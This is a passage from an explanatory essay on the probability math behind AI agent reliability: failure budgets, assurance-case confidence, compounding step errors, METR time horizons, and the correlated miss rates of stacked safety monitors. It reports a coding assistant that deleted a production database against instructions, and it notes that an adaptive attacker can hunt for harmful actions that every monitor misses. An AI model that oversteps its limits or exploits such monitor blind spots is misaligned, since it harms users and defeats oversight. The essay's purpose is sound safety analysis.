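Basic composition still holds when an agent chooses its next query after seeing the answers to earlier ones, as agents usually do. Given the earlier outputs, the next algorithm is ε-differentially private whichever one the agent picks, so the conditional probability of its output changes by a factor of at most e^ε between neighboring datasets. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole sequence of outputs is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the exponents add as before. Steps that read only earlier outputs, not the personal data, add no privacy loss.

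This works because ε is a worst-case bound. It covers every dataset and every output, so a later step's bound holds whatever the earlier steps output.

An average failure rate gives no such protection. Suppose a tool for reading documents fails on every document that contains a table and on no others. If 1% of the company's documents contain tables, the tool's average failure rate is 1%. If an earlier step starts sending it only documents with tables, the rate rises to 100%, though nobody has changed the tool. A worst-case guarantee would limit the probability of failure to 1% on each permitted document, where the chance comes from the tool's own randomness. A sum of such guarantees holds even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

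Nobody can test a language model on every input, so its measured failure rate is nearly always an average. A clean-prefix rate is also an average, taken over the inputs that the pipeline produces in successful runs. The sum of the clean-prefix rates is a valid guarantee for the pipeline as tested, but it may not hold if the company changes an earlier step or starts serving different customers.

Sometimes the agent chooses how much privacy loss to allow in the next step, as well as which algorithm to run. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this case. A filter stops the process before the total loss exceeds a preset limit, while an odometer tracks the loss so far without imposing a limit. *DDUO* (2021), a paper about checking programs for differential privacy, points out that this freedom does not worsen the bound on total loss under basic composition. Under advanced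 composition, early filters gave somewhat worse bounds, but Whitehouse and colleagues later built one that matches the ordinary theorem, including its constants.

A filter also works for failure budgets. An agent that doesn't know how many steps it will take can add up the failure limits as it goes and stop before the total passes 2%. Each limit must hold given what has happened so far in that run. An average over all runs isn't enough, because the agent may tend to continue in the runs where the next step is likely to fail.

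### Replacing ideal components one at a time

Some components are meant to imitate an ideal one. For example, a compressed language model should behave like the larger model it was made from. The sum rule can bound how much a pipeline of real components differs from a pipeline of ideal ones.

The bound uses statistical distance, also called total variation distance. For two random outputs, this is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under their two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

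Suppose the ideal components in a pipeline are replaced with real ones, one at a time, starting with the last. When component k is replaced, its inputs still come from ideal components. Let dₖ be the statistical distance between the outputs of the real and ideal versions of component k on those inputs. The later components are the same before and after the replacement, and processing two outputs in the same way can't increase the distance between them, so the replacement changes the distribution of the final output by at most dₖ. All the replacements together change it by at most d₁ + … + dₙ. If the ideal pipeline causes some harm with probability q, the real one causes it with probability at most q + d₁ + … + dₙ.

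Developers who work backward from the last component can test each real component on ideal inputs, much as the first-failure argument requires only clean inputs.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of probabilities. When developers compress a model, they can calculate the distance between its probabilities and the original's at each token of texts that the original wrote. If the average distance is 0.0001 and answers are 500 tokens long, the distances add up to 0.05 per answer. If the original gives some kind of harmful answer 1% of the time, the compressed model therefore gives it at most 6% of the time, even if nobody thought to test for it.

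The method requires an ideal component with known probabilities. It also counts harmless differences, so two models that write equally good replies in different words may have a distance close to 1.

A small statistical distance can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an algorithm publishes the complete record of one person chosen at random from a million. Changing any one person's data changes the output distribution by a statistical distance of only one in a million, yet every run exposes somebody. Steinke notes that statistical distance isn't sensitive enough to rare bad events to be a good measure of privacy.

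### Adams's theorem

Developers also add up doubts about the reasoning behind a safety claim. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, but the premises themselves may be uncertain. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* defines a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. It starts from a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with the first proof, in 1966.

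The theorem follows from the union bound, because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates why validity matters. If you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, nothing follows about Mary and Sue, because Sue might still beat Mary. Likewise, if a safety argument has a gap in its logic, adding up the doubts about its premises does not give an upper limit on the doubt about its conclusion.

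Adams and Levine also state a partial converse. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion depends on every one of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of theirs, up to 100%. With 100 such premises, each with an uncertainty of 1%, the conclusion's uncertainty can therefore reach 100%.

Redundancy can get around this limit. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer, but the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 6.29. The chance of 30 or more wrong answers is then at most 6.29/30, or 21%, even if the errors are related.

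A refined version of the theorem gives each premise a weight. A premise the argument can't do without has weight 1, one that matters only if at least one other premise is also false has weight 1/2, and an irrelevant one has weight 0. In the survey, each of the 629 answers has weight 1/30.

We can apply this to a majority vote among three AI models that are each wrong 10% of the time. The vote is wrong only if at least two models are, so each model's error has a weight of 1/2 and the vote is wrong at most 15% of the time. It reaches that limit if each of the three pairs of models is wrong together on a different 5% of questions. So without evidence about how the errors are related, a majority vote may be worse than a single model. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

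### Adding doubts in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It divides a main claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until it reaches test results, analyses and assumptions. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building such cases. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats confidence in a claim as the assessor's own probability that it is true, and doubt as 1 minus that probability. By Adams's theorem, the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its subclaims.

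*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby take up one of its claims, that the developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day, the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection, and the system goes offline within a day after that. Confidence in these subclaims was 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively. The doubts add up to 115%, so the guaranteed confidence in the claim is zero. Multiplying the three confidence figures gives 21.8%.

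Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here because each subclaim assumes that the one before it holds. That is correct only if the assessors made the same assumption when they answered. The 81%, for example, has to be their confidence in the update assuming that detection works.

The main objection to adding doubts is that it always gives low confidence in the top claim of a large argument. If an argument rests on 256 pieces of evidence, each with 99% confidence, adding the doubts gives a guaranteed confidence of zero, and even multiplying the confidences gives only 7.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby, who once proposed both calculations, no longer recommend either for general use. They object that both give low results for every large argument, almost regardless of how the argument works.

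Their alternative is to choose a formula according to why a claim has several subclaims. The following figures are for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relationship among the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
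| Each builds on the one before, with 89% and 95% for the later two given the earlier ones | Chain rule | 76.1% |
| They cover separate situations, which carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and they overlap completely | Largest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

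The higher figures are justified only if the developer can defend the extra assumptions. The partial converse of Adams's theorem shows that no formula can guarantee more than 55% if the claim needs all three subclaims and nothing else is known. The weighted average gives only the probability that the claim holds in a single situation drawn from that mix. But if the claim is that the system is safe in all three kinds of situation, doubt about any one of them counts against the whole claim, so the doubts are added as before.

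Averages can also hide a weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found implausible results from all of them. In one kind of example, a claim has 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one. If confidence is 99% in each strong subclaim and 10% in the weak one, the average is about 95%, but adding the doubts gives zero confidence in the claim because they total more than 100%.

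Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 tests the logic of an argument before anyone calculates a number, and that reviewers would reject a subclaim with 10% confidence at that stage. But a subclaim with 80% confidence might pass the review and barely change the average. They accept that a calculation as sensitive as the sum of doubts can help to show where an argument needs more work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise says the numbers are likely to be useful mainly for comparisons, even if they can't give an absolute probability that the main claim is true.

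Doubt about an argument also adds to the risk that the argument is about. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the company is 99% confident in its argument that the customer pipeline fails on at most 6.5% of requests, and assumes the worst, a failure on every request, if the argument is wrong. The limit on the overall risk is then about 7.4%. At 80% confidence, it rises to 25.2%, and most of that comes from doubt about the argument.

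## Multiplying success rates along a chain

People who discuss long AI tasks usually multiply success rates instead of adding failure rates. They reason that if each of n steps succeeds with probability a, the whole chain succeeds with probability aⁿ. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue for running several agents on every step. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete 90.4% of ten-step workflows, 36.6% of 100-step workflows and 0.004% of 1,000-step workflows. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) starts from 90% per step, which gives about 35% over ten steps.

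The formula also makes small improvements in per-step success look valuable. A chain's success rate falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 − a) steps, which is 69 steps when a is 99% and 693 when a is 99.9%. An agent that fails a tenth as often per step can therefore complete chains about ten times as long with the same success rate.

The argument has four premises:

- The task succeeds exactly when every step does.
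- No later step repairs an error.
- Every step has the same success rate.
- The steps are independent, or a is the success rate after a clean start, in which case the product is exact by the chain rule.

Patel and colleagues assume that steps succeed or fail independently. Morris and colleagues warn that the assumptions rarely hold exactly, because a shared outage can make several steps fail together, while retries and human help rescue some runs. The true success rate may be higher or lower than aⁿ.

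### Which steps count

If 20 of the 100 steps don't matter, perhaps because the agent looks up facts it never uses, the success rate at 99% per step is 0.99⁸⁰, or 44.8%, instead of 36.6%.

The rate also has to match the size of the step. Ten steps at 99% equal one larger step at 90.4%, so the product is the same whether a developer counts 100 small steps or ten large ones. But a developer who measures 99% on whole customer requests and then applies that rate to each of the ten model calls inside a request counts the same failures ten times.

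A task can also fail without any failed step. Lin and colleagues ran agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and gave them up to 50 steps per task. They counted a step as an error if it left the agent farther from its goal, according to an expert planning program. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.4% of 512 runs. Their figures imply that about 22% of its error-free runs still failed. This is possible because an agent can use up its 50 steps without ever getting farther from its goal.

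### Errors that later steps repair

Suppose each step of a pipeline revises a draft. It spoils a correct draft 2% of the time and corrects a wrong one half of the time. If wₖ is the chance that the draft is wrong after step k, then

wₖ₊₁ = 0.5 × wₖ + 0.02 × (1 − wₖ)

If the initial draft is correct, the chance that the draft is wrong is 2% after one step, 2.96% after two and 3.42% after three. It levels off at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.5), or about 3.8%, where corrections balance new errors. After 100 steps, the final draft is therefore wrong about 3.8% of the time, whereas the product rule gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 86.7%.

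The 86.7% is the chance that the draft was wrong at some point during the run. This is the relevant figure for a violation that no later step can undo. If each step has a 2% chance of sending a customer's records to a stranger, 86.7% of runs include a leak.

Developers can make a pipeline more reliable by checking each step's result and retrying the step if the check rejects it. This helps far more than restarting the whole chain. With 100 steps at 99% each, independent attempts and a perfect check, a second attempt at the whole chain raises the success rate from 36.6% to 59.8%, while a second attempt at each failed step raises it to 99%.

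Real checks make mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyze a pipeline that tries each step up to R times, keeps the first result that passes the check, and stops if none does. Suppose that, whenever all the earlier results are correct, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability at most α. Then all N steps end with correct results with probability at least

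[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

For 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step, a ρ of one half and an α of 0.02%, this is 95.7%. The steps needn't be independent, because the limits hold after every correct history. Extra attempts make the pipeline less likely to get stuck, but they don't catch errors that the check lets through. To guarantee 90% success over 100 steps, α has to be below about 0.1%, however many retries the developer allows.

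The limit on ρ is a strong assumption. If a model can't read a certain kind of document, it will probably fail on every attempt, so for those documents ρ is close to 1. A model's earlier mistakes can also affect its later attempts. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues for this effect, which is known as self-conditioning. The chance of repair may then be well below the constant one half used in the example.

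Repairing an error also takes time. Lin and colleagues studied what happened after an agent's first error in ALFWorld. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before. Yet only 10% of all runs with an error succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B, and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps the agents spent undoing the damage. Harder games could also explain part of the result, since they produce both more errors and more failures.

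### The half-life model

To test whether the failure rate stays constant, researchers need tasks of different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports agents' results on 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It measures each task's length by how long the task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

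Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the data: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which an agent needs to get right, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

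The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. Ord's curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but Ord made no formal statistical comparison. Human results didn't fit the model. People succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

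Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas a constant failure rate implies about three times. Success therefore falls faster on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and more slowly on long ones. A formula with an extra number, the shape κ, can describe this:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

A κ of 1 gives the half-life model, and a κ below 1 gives a failure rate that appears to decline as the task goes on. The range of four to six times corresponds to a κ from about 0.8 down to 0.6. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates probably do decline during a task.

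That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the two-hour figure would be 58% squared, or 34%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, although it is constant within every task, because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly those with the eight-hour half-life. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that any curve with a κ of at most 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks whose failure rates rise.

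### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs can help separate differences in failure rate between tasks from changes in the rate during a task. If the failure rate stays constant during each task, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, then two successes in a row on a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found that leading models' rate of succeeding twice in a row was often higher than a constant rate allows. This happens when tasks differ so much in difficulty that, once the analysis accounts for those differences, the risk of failure grows faster than a task's length. For pairs of runs from separate batches, the result was statistically clear for all five leading models in an older data release and for three of five in a newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that people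 had been timed on, the result was clear for three of five models in the older release and none of ten in the newer one.

Even a clear result could arise either because the agent fails more often as a task goes on or because long tasks are harder from the beginning. METR's data can't show which, because each task has only one length.

Zhao therefore built a task that comes in several lengths. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The 24-step version is the first half of the 48-step version. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but 573 of 800 did when the task continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task continued to step 96.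 Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

The failure rate also rose within a run. If it had stayed constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have equaled the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, the chance of getting all 48 right was on average 49.5 percentage points lower than that square.

These tasks involve only arithmetic, and both models are fairly small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that use tools. But a failure rate measured on short tasks can't always be extended to long ones. Splitting a long task may help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the failure rate returned to the level of a short task. A real pipeline would need to verify that intermediate value.

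### What a 27-hour time horizon implies

Time horizons have grown quickly since Ord's analysis. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

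A 50% success rate is too low for most safety claims, and the shape of the curve makes a large difference at higher rates. The table below shows the longest task an agent with a 27-hour horizon could complete at each success rate, assuming either a constant failure rate or a κ of 0.7, which is within the range Hamilton found for earlier models.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | κ = 0.7 |
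|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 9 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Kwa and colleagues said their dataset was too small to measure time horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%. A developer who needs a 99% success rate should therefore test the agent directly on short tasks instead of calculating its 99% horizon from its 50% horizon.

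### How strongly steps depend on one another

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld between success at a step and success at all the steps before it. When this correlation is positive, the product of the marginal success rates is lower than the chain's actual success rate. They ran each game several times and compared runs of the same game, so that differences in difficulty between games wouldn't inflate the correlation.

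The correlation depended heavily on what counted as a successful step:

| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't move the agent away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| It moves the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All of these values are clearly above zero except those in the first row, where the Qwen figure is borderline and the Llama figure could be zero.

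Small correlations can matter over many steps. Using the definition in the first row, the product of Qwen's marginal success rates over 20 steps was 49.0%, but 62.2% of 20-step runs had no failed step. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. The 20-step figures correspond to an average failure rate of about 3.5% per step overall, but 2.3% when no earlier step had failed. Multiplying the marginal rates here gives a cautious estimate of the chance that no step fails.

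The correlation nearly disappeared when later steps didn't use earlier results. Lin and colleagues also gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. Only mathematics questions in a shared conversation showed a positive correlation, which was 0.089 and barely distinguishable from chance. For those questions, multiplying the model's stated confidences still gave far too high a success rate, mainly because the model was overconfident on each question. Correlation had about a tenth as much effect as overconfidence.

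### Markov models of whole runs

A Markov model can include both repair and fatal errors. It divides a run into states and assumes that the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current one. Some states are final, such as success and failure.

Suppose an agent is either working normally or dealing with an error. At each step of normal work, it finishes the task 10% of the time, makes an error 2% of the time and otherwise continues. At each step after an error, it recovers 50% of the time, fails for good 5% of the time and otherwise stays in the error state. Let u be its chance of eventually succeeding from normal work and v its chance from the error state. Then

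u = 0.10 + 0.88u + 0.02v

v = 0.50u + 0.45v

Solving these equations gives u = 98.2%. If every error were fatal, as the product rule assumes, the agent's chance of success would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83.3%. For a model with more states, the chances of eventual success from each unfinished state are (I − Q)⁻¹r, where Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the probability of finishing successfully in one step from each unfinished state.

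*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds such models from records of agents' runs. It groups similar steps into states, counts the transitions between them, and tests whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state is already known. If it does, the simple Markov model doesn't fit. In validation on controlled records imitating seven multi-agent systems, the program fitted a model to half of each set and predicted the share of runs in the other half that had succeeded by a given step. The predictions were never off by more than 5.3 percentage points.

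This shows that the method works on controlled data, but the paper leaves tests on raw records from standard agent benchmarks for future work. The model may not fit real agents as well. An agent that misread a document ten steps ago may appear to be working normally, so the model would need a separate state for unnoticed mistakes. Zhao's experiment points to another problem, which is that if the failure rate at a given step depends on the length of the whole task, a model fitted to short runs won't predict long ones correctly.

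### Finishing the task without doing harm

METR's time horizons and the ALFWorld results measure task success, but an agent can stop halfway without harming anyone or finish a task after causing harm. Morris and colleagues report that a pilot of their workflow system at three clinical sites completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs, but that figure doesn't show whether any completed run did something it shouldn't have or whether any incomplete run hurt a patient.

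Rabanser and colleagues have a language model review each run for forbidden acts, such as exposing personal data or deleting records. As an example, they cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

The compounding argument often fits harm better than it fits task success, because one serious violation breaks a promise that the agent will cause no harm, and later steps may be unable to undo it. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible violation, given that no earlier step had one, the risk is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63.2% over 1,000. As agents take on longer tasks, their violation rate per step has to fall to keep the risk per task the same.

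A constant per-step rate is less plausible for harm, because a step that only reads a file can't delete it. Developers should estimate separate rates for steps that send messages, spend money or change data, then multiply the corresponding success rates.

Retries can improve task success while increasing the risk of harm. In Liu and colleagues' example, each attempt has a 50% chance of being rejected, so a 100-step task takes about 200 attempts. If every attempt has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible violation, the risk rises from 9.5% for 100 attempts to about 18% for 200. Avoiding this requires checking each action before it takes effect, for instance by reading an email before the agent sends it.

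## Multiplying the miss rates of stacked monitors

Developers who stack two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions usually multiply the rates and claim that the pair misses 1%. But the pair could still miss 10% if both monitors miss the same actions, so claiming a lower rate requires evidence that they miss different ones.

### Why designers multiply

The habit of multiplying miss rates comes from hardware. If two pumps wear out at unrelated times, the chance that both are broken is the product of their separate chances. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) point out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that hardware designers assume parts fail mainly through separate wear, not through a design fault that every copy shares.

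Software doesn't wear out, and an identical copy of a program has the same faults as the original. Engineers who wanted redundancy therefore used N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program from one specification, and all the versions run and take a majority vote. They hoped the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Complete independence would let engineers build arbitrarily reliable systems from arbitrarily unreliable parts, but it rarely if ever occurs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini observe in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). A developer who buys a second AI monitor from another company is also hoping that the two monitors will make unrelated mistakes.

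### Shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee showed why developing programs separately isn't enough, even if the teams never communicate. The same argument applies to monitors.

Imagine all the monitors that different teams might build for a job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss harmful case x. This is the difficulty of the case. If we pick two of these monitors at random, each misses case x with probability θ(x). The teams worked separately, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all harmful cases, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance,

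P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate of a single monitor, so the first term is the designer's product. The second term is a variance that measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. It can't be negative, so the product is never higher than the stack's average miss rate, and the two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and each monitor misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 80% of them. Each monitor then misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80%, or 8.9%, of all harmful cases. Two stacked monitors miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.8², or 6.4%, rather than the 0.8% that squaring 8.9% would give. The second monitor misses 72% of the cases that get past the first, because about nine in ten of those cases are hard.

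Extra monitors help slowly, because they mostly face the same hard cases:

| Monitors | Actual joint miss rate | Product of the miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.000000003% |

The error is smaller when difficulty varies less. If two monitors each missed 40% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other half, together they would miss 26% of all cases, while multiplying their overall miss rates of 50% would give 25%.

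Failures can be rare without being independent. Eckhardt and Lee gave a hypothetical example in which programs fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because the example assumes that some inputs are harder than others, the vote cuts it by a factor of about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion then takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

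Their formula describes the average pair, and a particular pair may do better or worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the result depends on the variance, which is hard to estimate, and so treats the model as mainly conceptual. A developer could estimate the variance by counting how often monitors miss the same labelled cases, but that count already gives the joint miss rate.

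### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

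Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with only about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The results for individual pairs varied widely. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. But the California program failed on all 323 of the inputs on which the Virginia program failed, so using both would have been no safer than using the Virginia program alone. Many other pairs never failed together.

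About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. The programmers also gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as the difficulty model would suggest.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem and might not extend to others. They concluded that redundancy may be less effective than the product predicts, not that it is useless. Some advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

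### Monitors that differ on purpose

Instead of hoping that separate teams will differ, a designer can require them to use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to this case. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of a case for monitors built by methods A and B, then

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

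The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the joint miss rate is lower than the product. Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory.

In the earlier example, suppose the second monitor also misses 80% of a hard tenth of cases and 1% of the rest, but its hard tenth doesn't overlap with the first monitor's. Each monitor alone still misses 8.9% of cases, but together they miss only 0.17%, about a fifth of the product of their individual miss rates.

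Using different methods doesn't protect monitors against a mistake in the specification they share. Airbus uses diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing believed diversity would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Likewise, two monitors that correctly enforce the same incomplete policy will both allow whatever the policy leaves out.

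### Rules and language models as monitors

Text-pattern rules and language models work in very different ways, so they are a natural test of deliberate diversity. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of 174 such rules and four language-model judges, which read a proposed action and return a verdict. The test set contained 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked, and no adversary adapted to the monitors. All the monitors inspected the same action, unlike checks placed between agents, which can also change what the next agent receives.

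The same judge appears in both of these pairs:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Product | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |
| Rule layer and judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |

The rule layer is less accurate than the second judge but a much better partner for the first.

To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. If J is the joint miss rate of k monitors with miss rates m₁, …, mₖ, the number of equivalent layers is

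n = ln J / ln g, where g = (m₁ × … × mₖ)^(1/k)

Here g is the geometric mean of the miss rates. If the misses are independent, J equals gᵏ and n equals k. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rule layer and the judge, n is about 2.1.

This number should be compared with its floor, the value it takes when the other monitors also miss every case that the best monitor misses. The floor is ln(min m) / ln g. It is 1 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer and the judge, but it rises when the monitors differ greatly in accuracy. A weaker set of rules in the same experiment missed 85.7% of cases. Its pairs with the judges had floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so their values of 1.91 to 1.97 equivalent layers do little to show that the monitors are almost independent.

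The results also depend on how the evaluator counts cases that a monitor refers to a human. One judge referred 47 of the 560 cases. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Counting them as misses is right when no human is there to review them. Under that stricter count, any two of the four judges together were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer combined with any one judge was equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09.

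Using judges from different vendors made little difference. Yang tested a fifth judge from another vendor on part of the data. Under the strict count, its pairs with the other judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairs from a single vendor.

A monitor's own miss rate poorly predicts how many more cases it will catch when added to a stack. Under the strict count, the four possible stacks of three judges missed between 19 and 32 of the 560 cases. Adding the fourth judge left 19 misses each time, while adding the rule layer instead left only 2 to 4. When Yang added more rules to the rule layer, its miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the cases that any three-judge stack had missed.

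Yang's results, including the formal tests, don't establish that rules and judges fail independently. The pair in the table had only seven joint misses, so its true joint miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On another research team's set of cases, where every monitor missed most cases, the misses of rule and judge pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

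Independence also helps little if a monitor is inaccurate. In the part of Yang's data that the rules weren't designed for, the rule layer missed 52.9% of cases. Even if its misses were independent of a judge's, it would let through about half of what the judge missed.

The monitors' misses overlap partly because some cases are harder for all of them. Yang scored each case by how many of the other monitors missed it, and estimated that this score accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on which monitors supplied the score and how referrals were counted. We can't tell from the data what causes the rest.

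A joint miss rate measured on a fixed set of cases may not hold against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker can search for cases that all the monitors miss.

### Common causes

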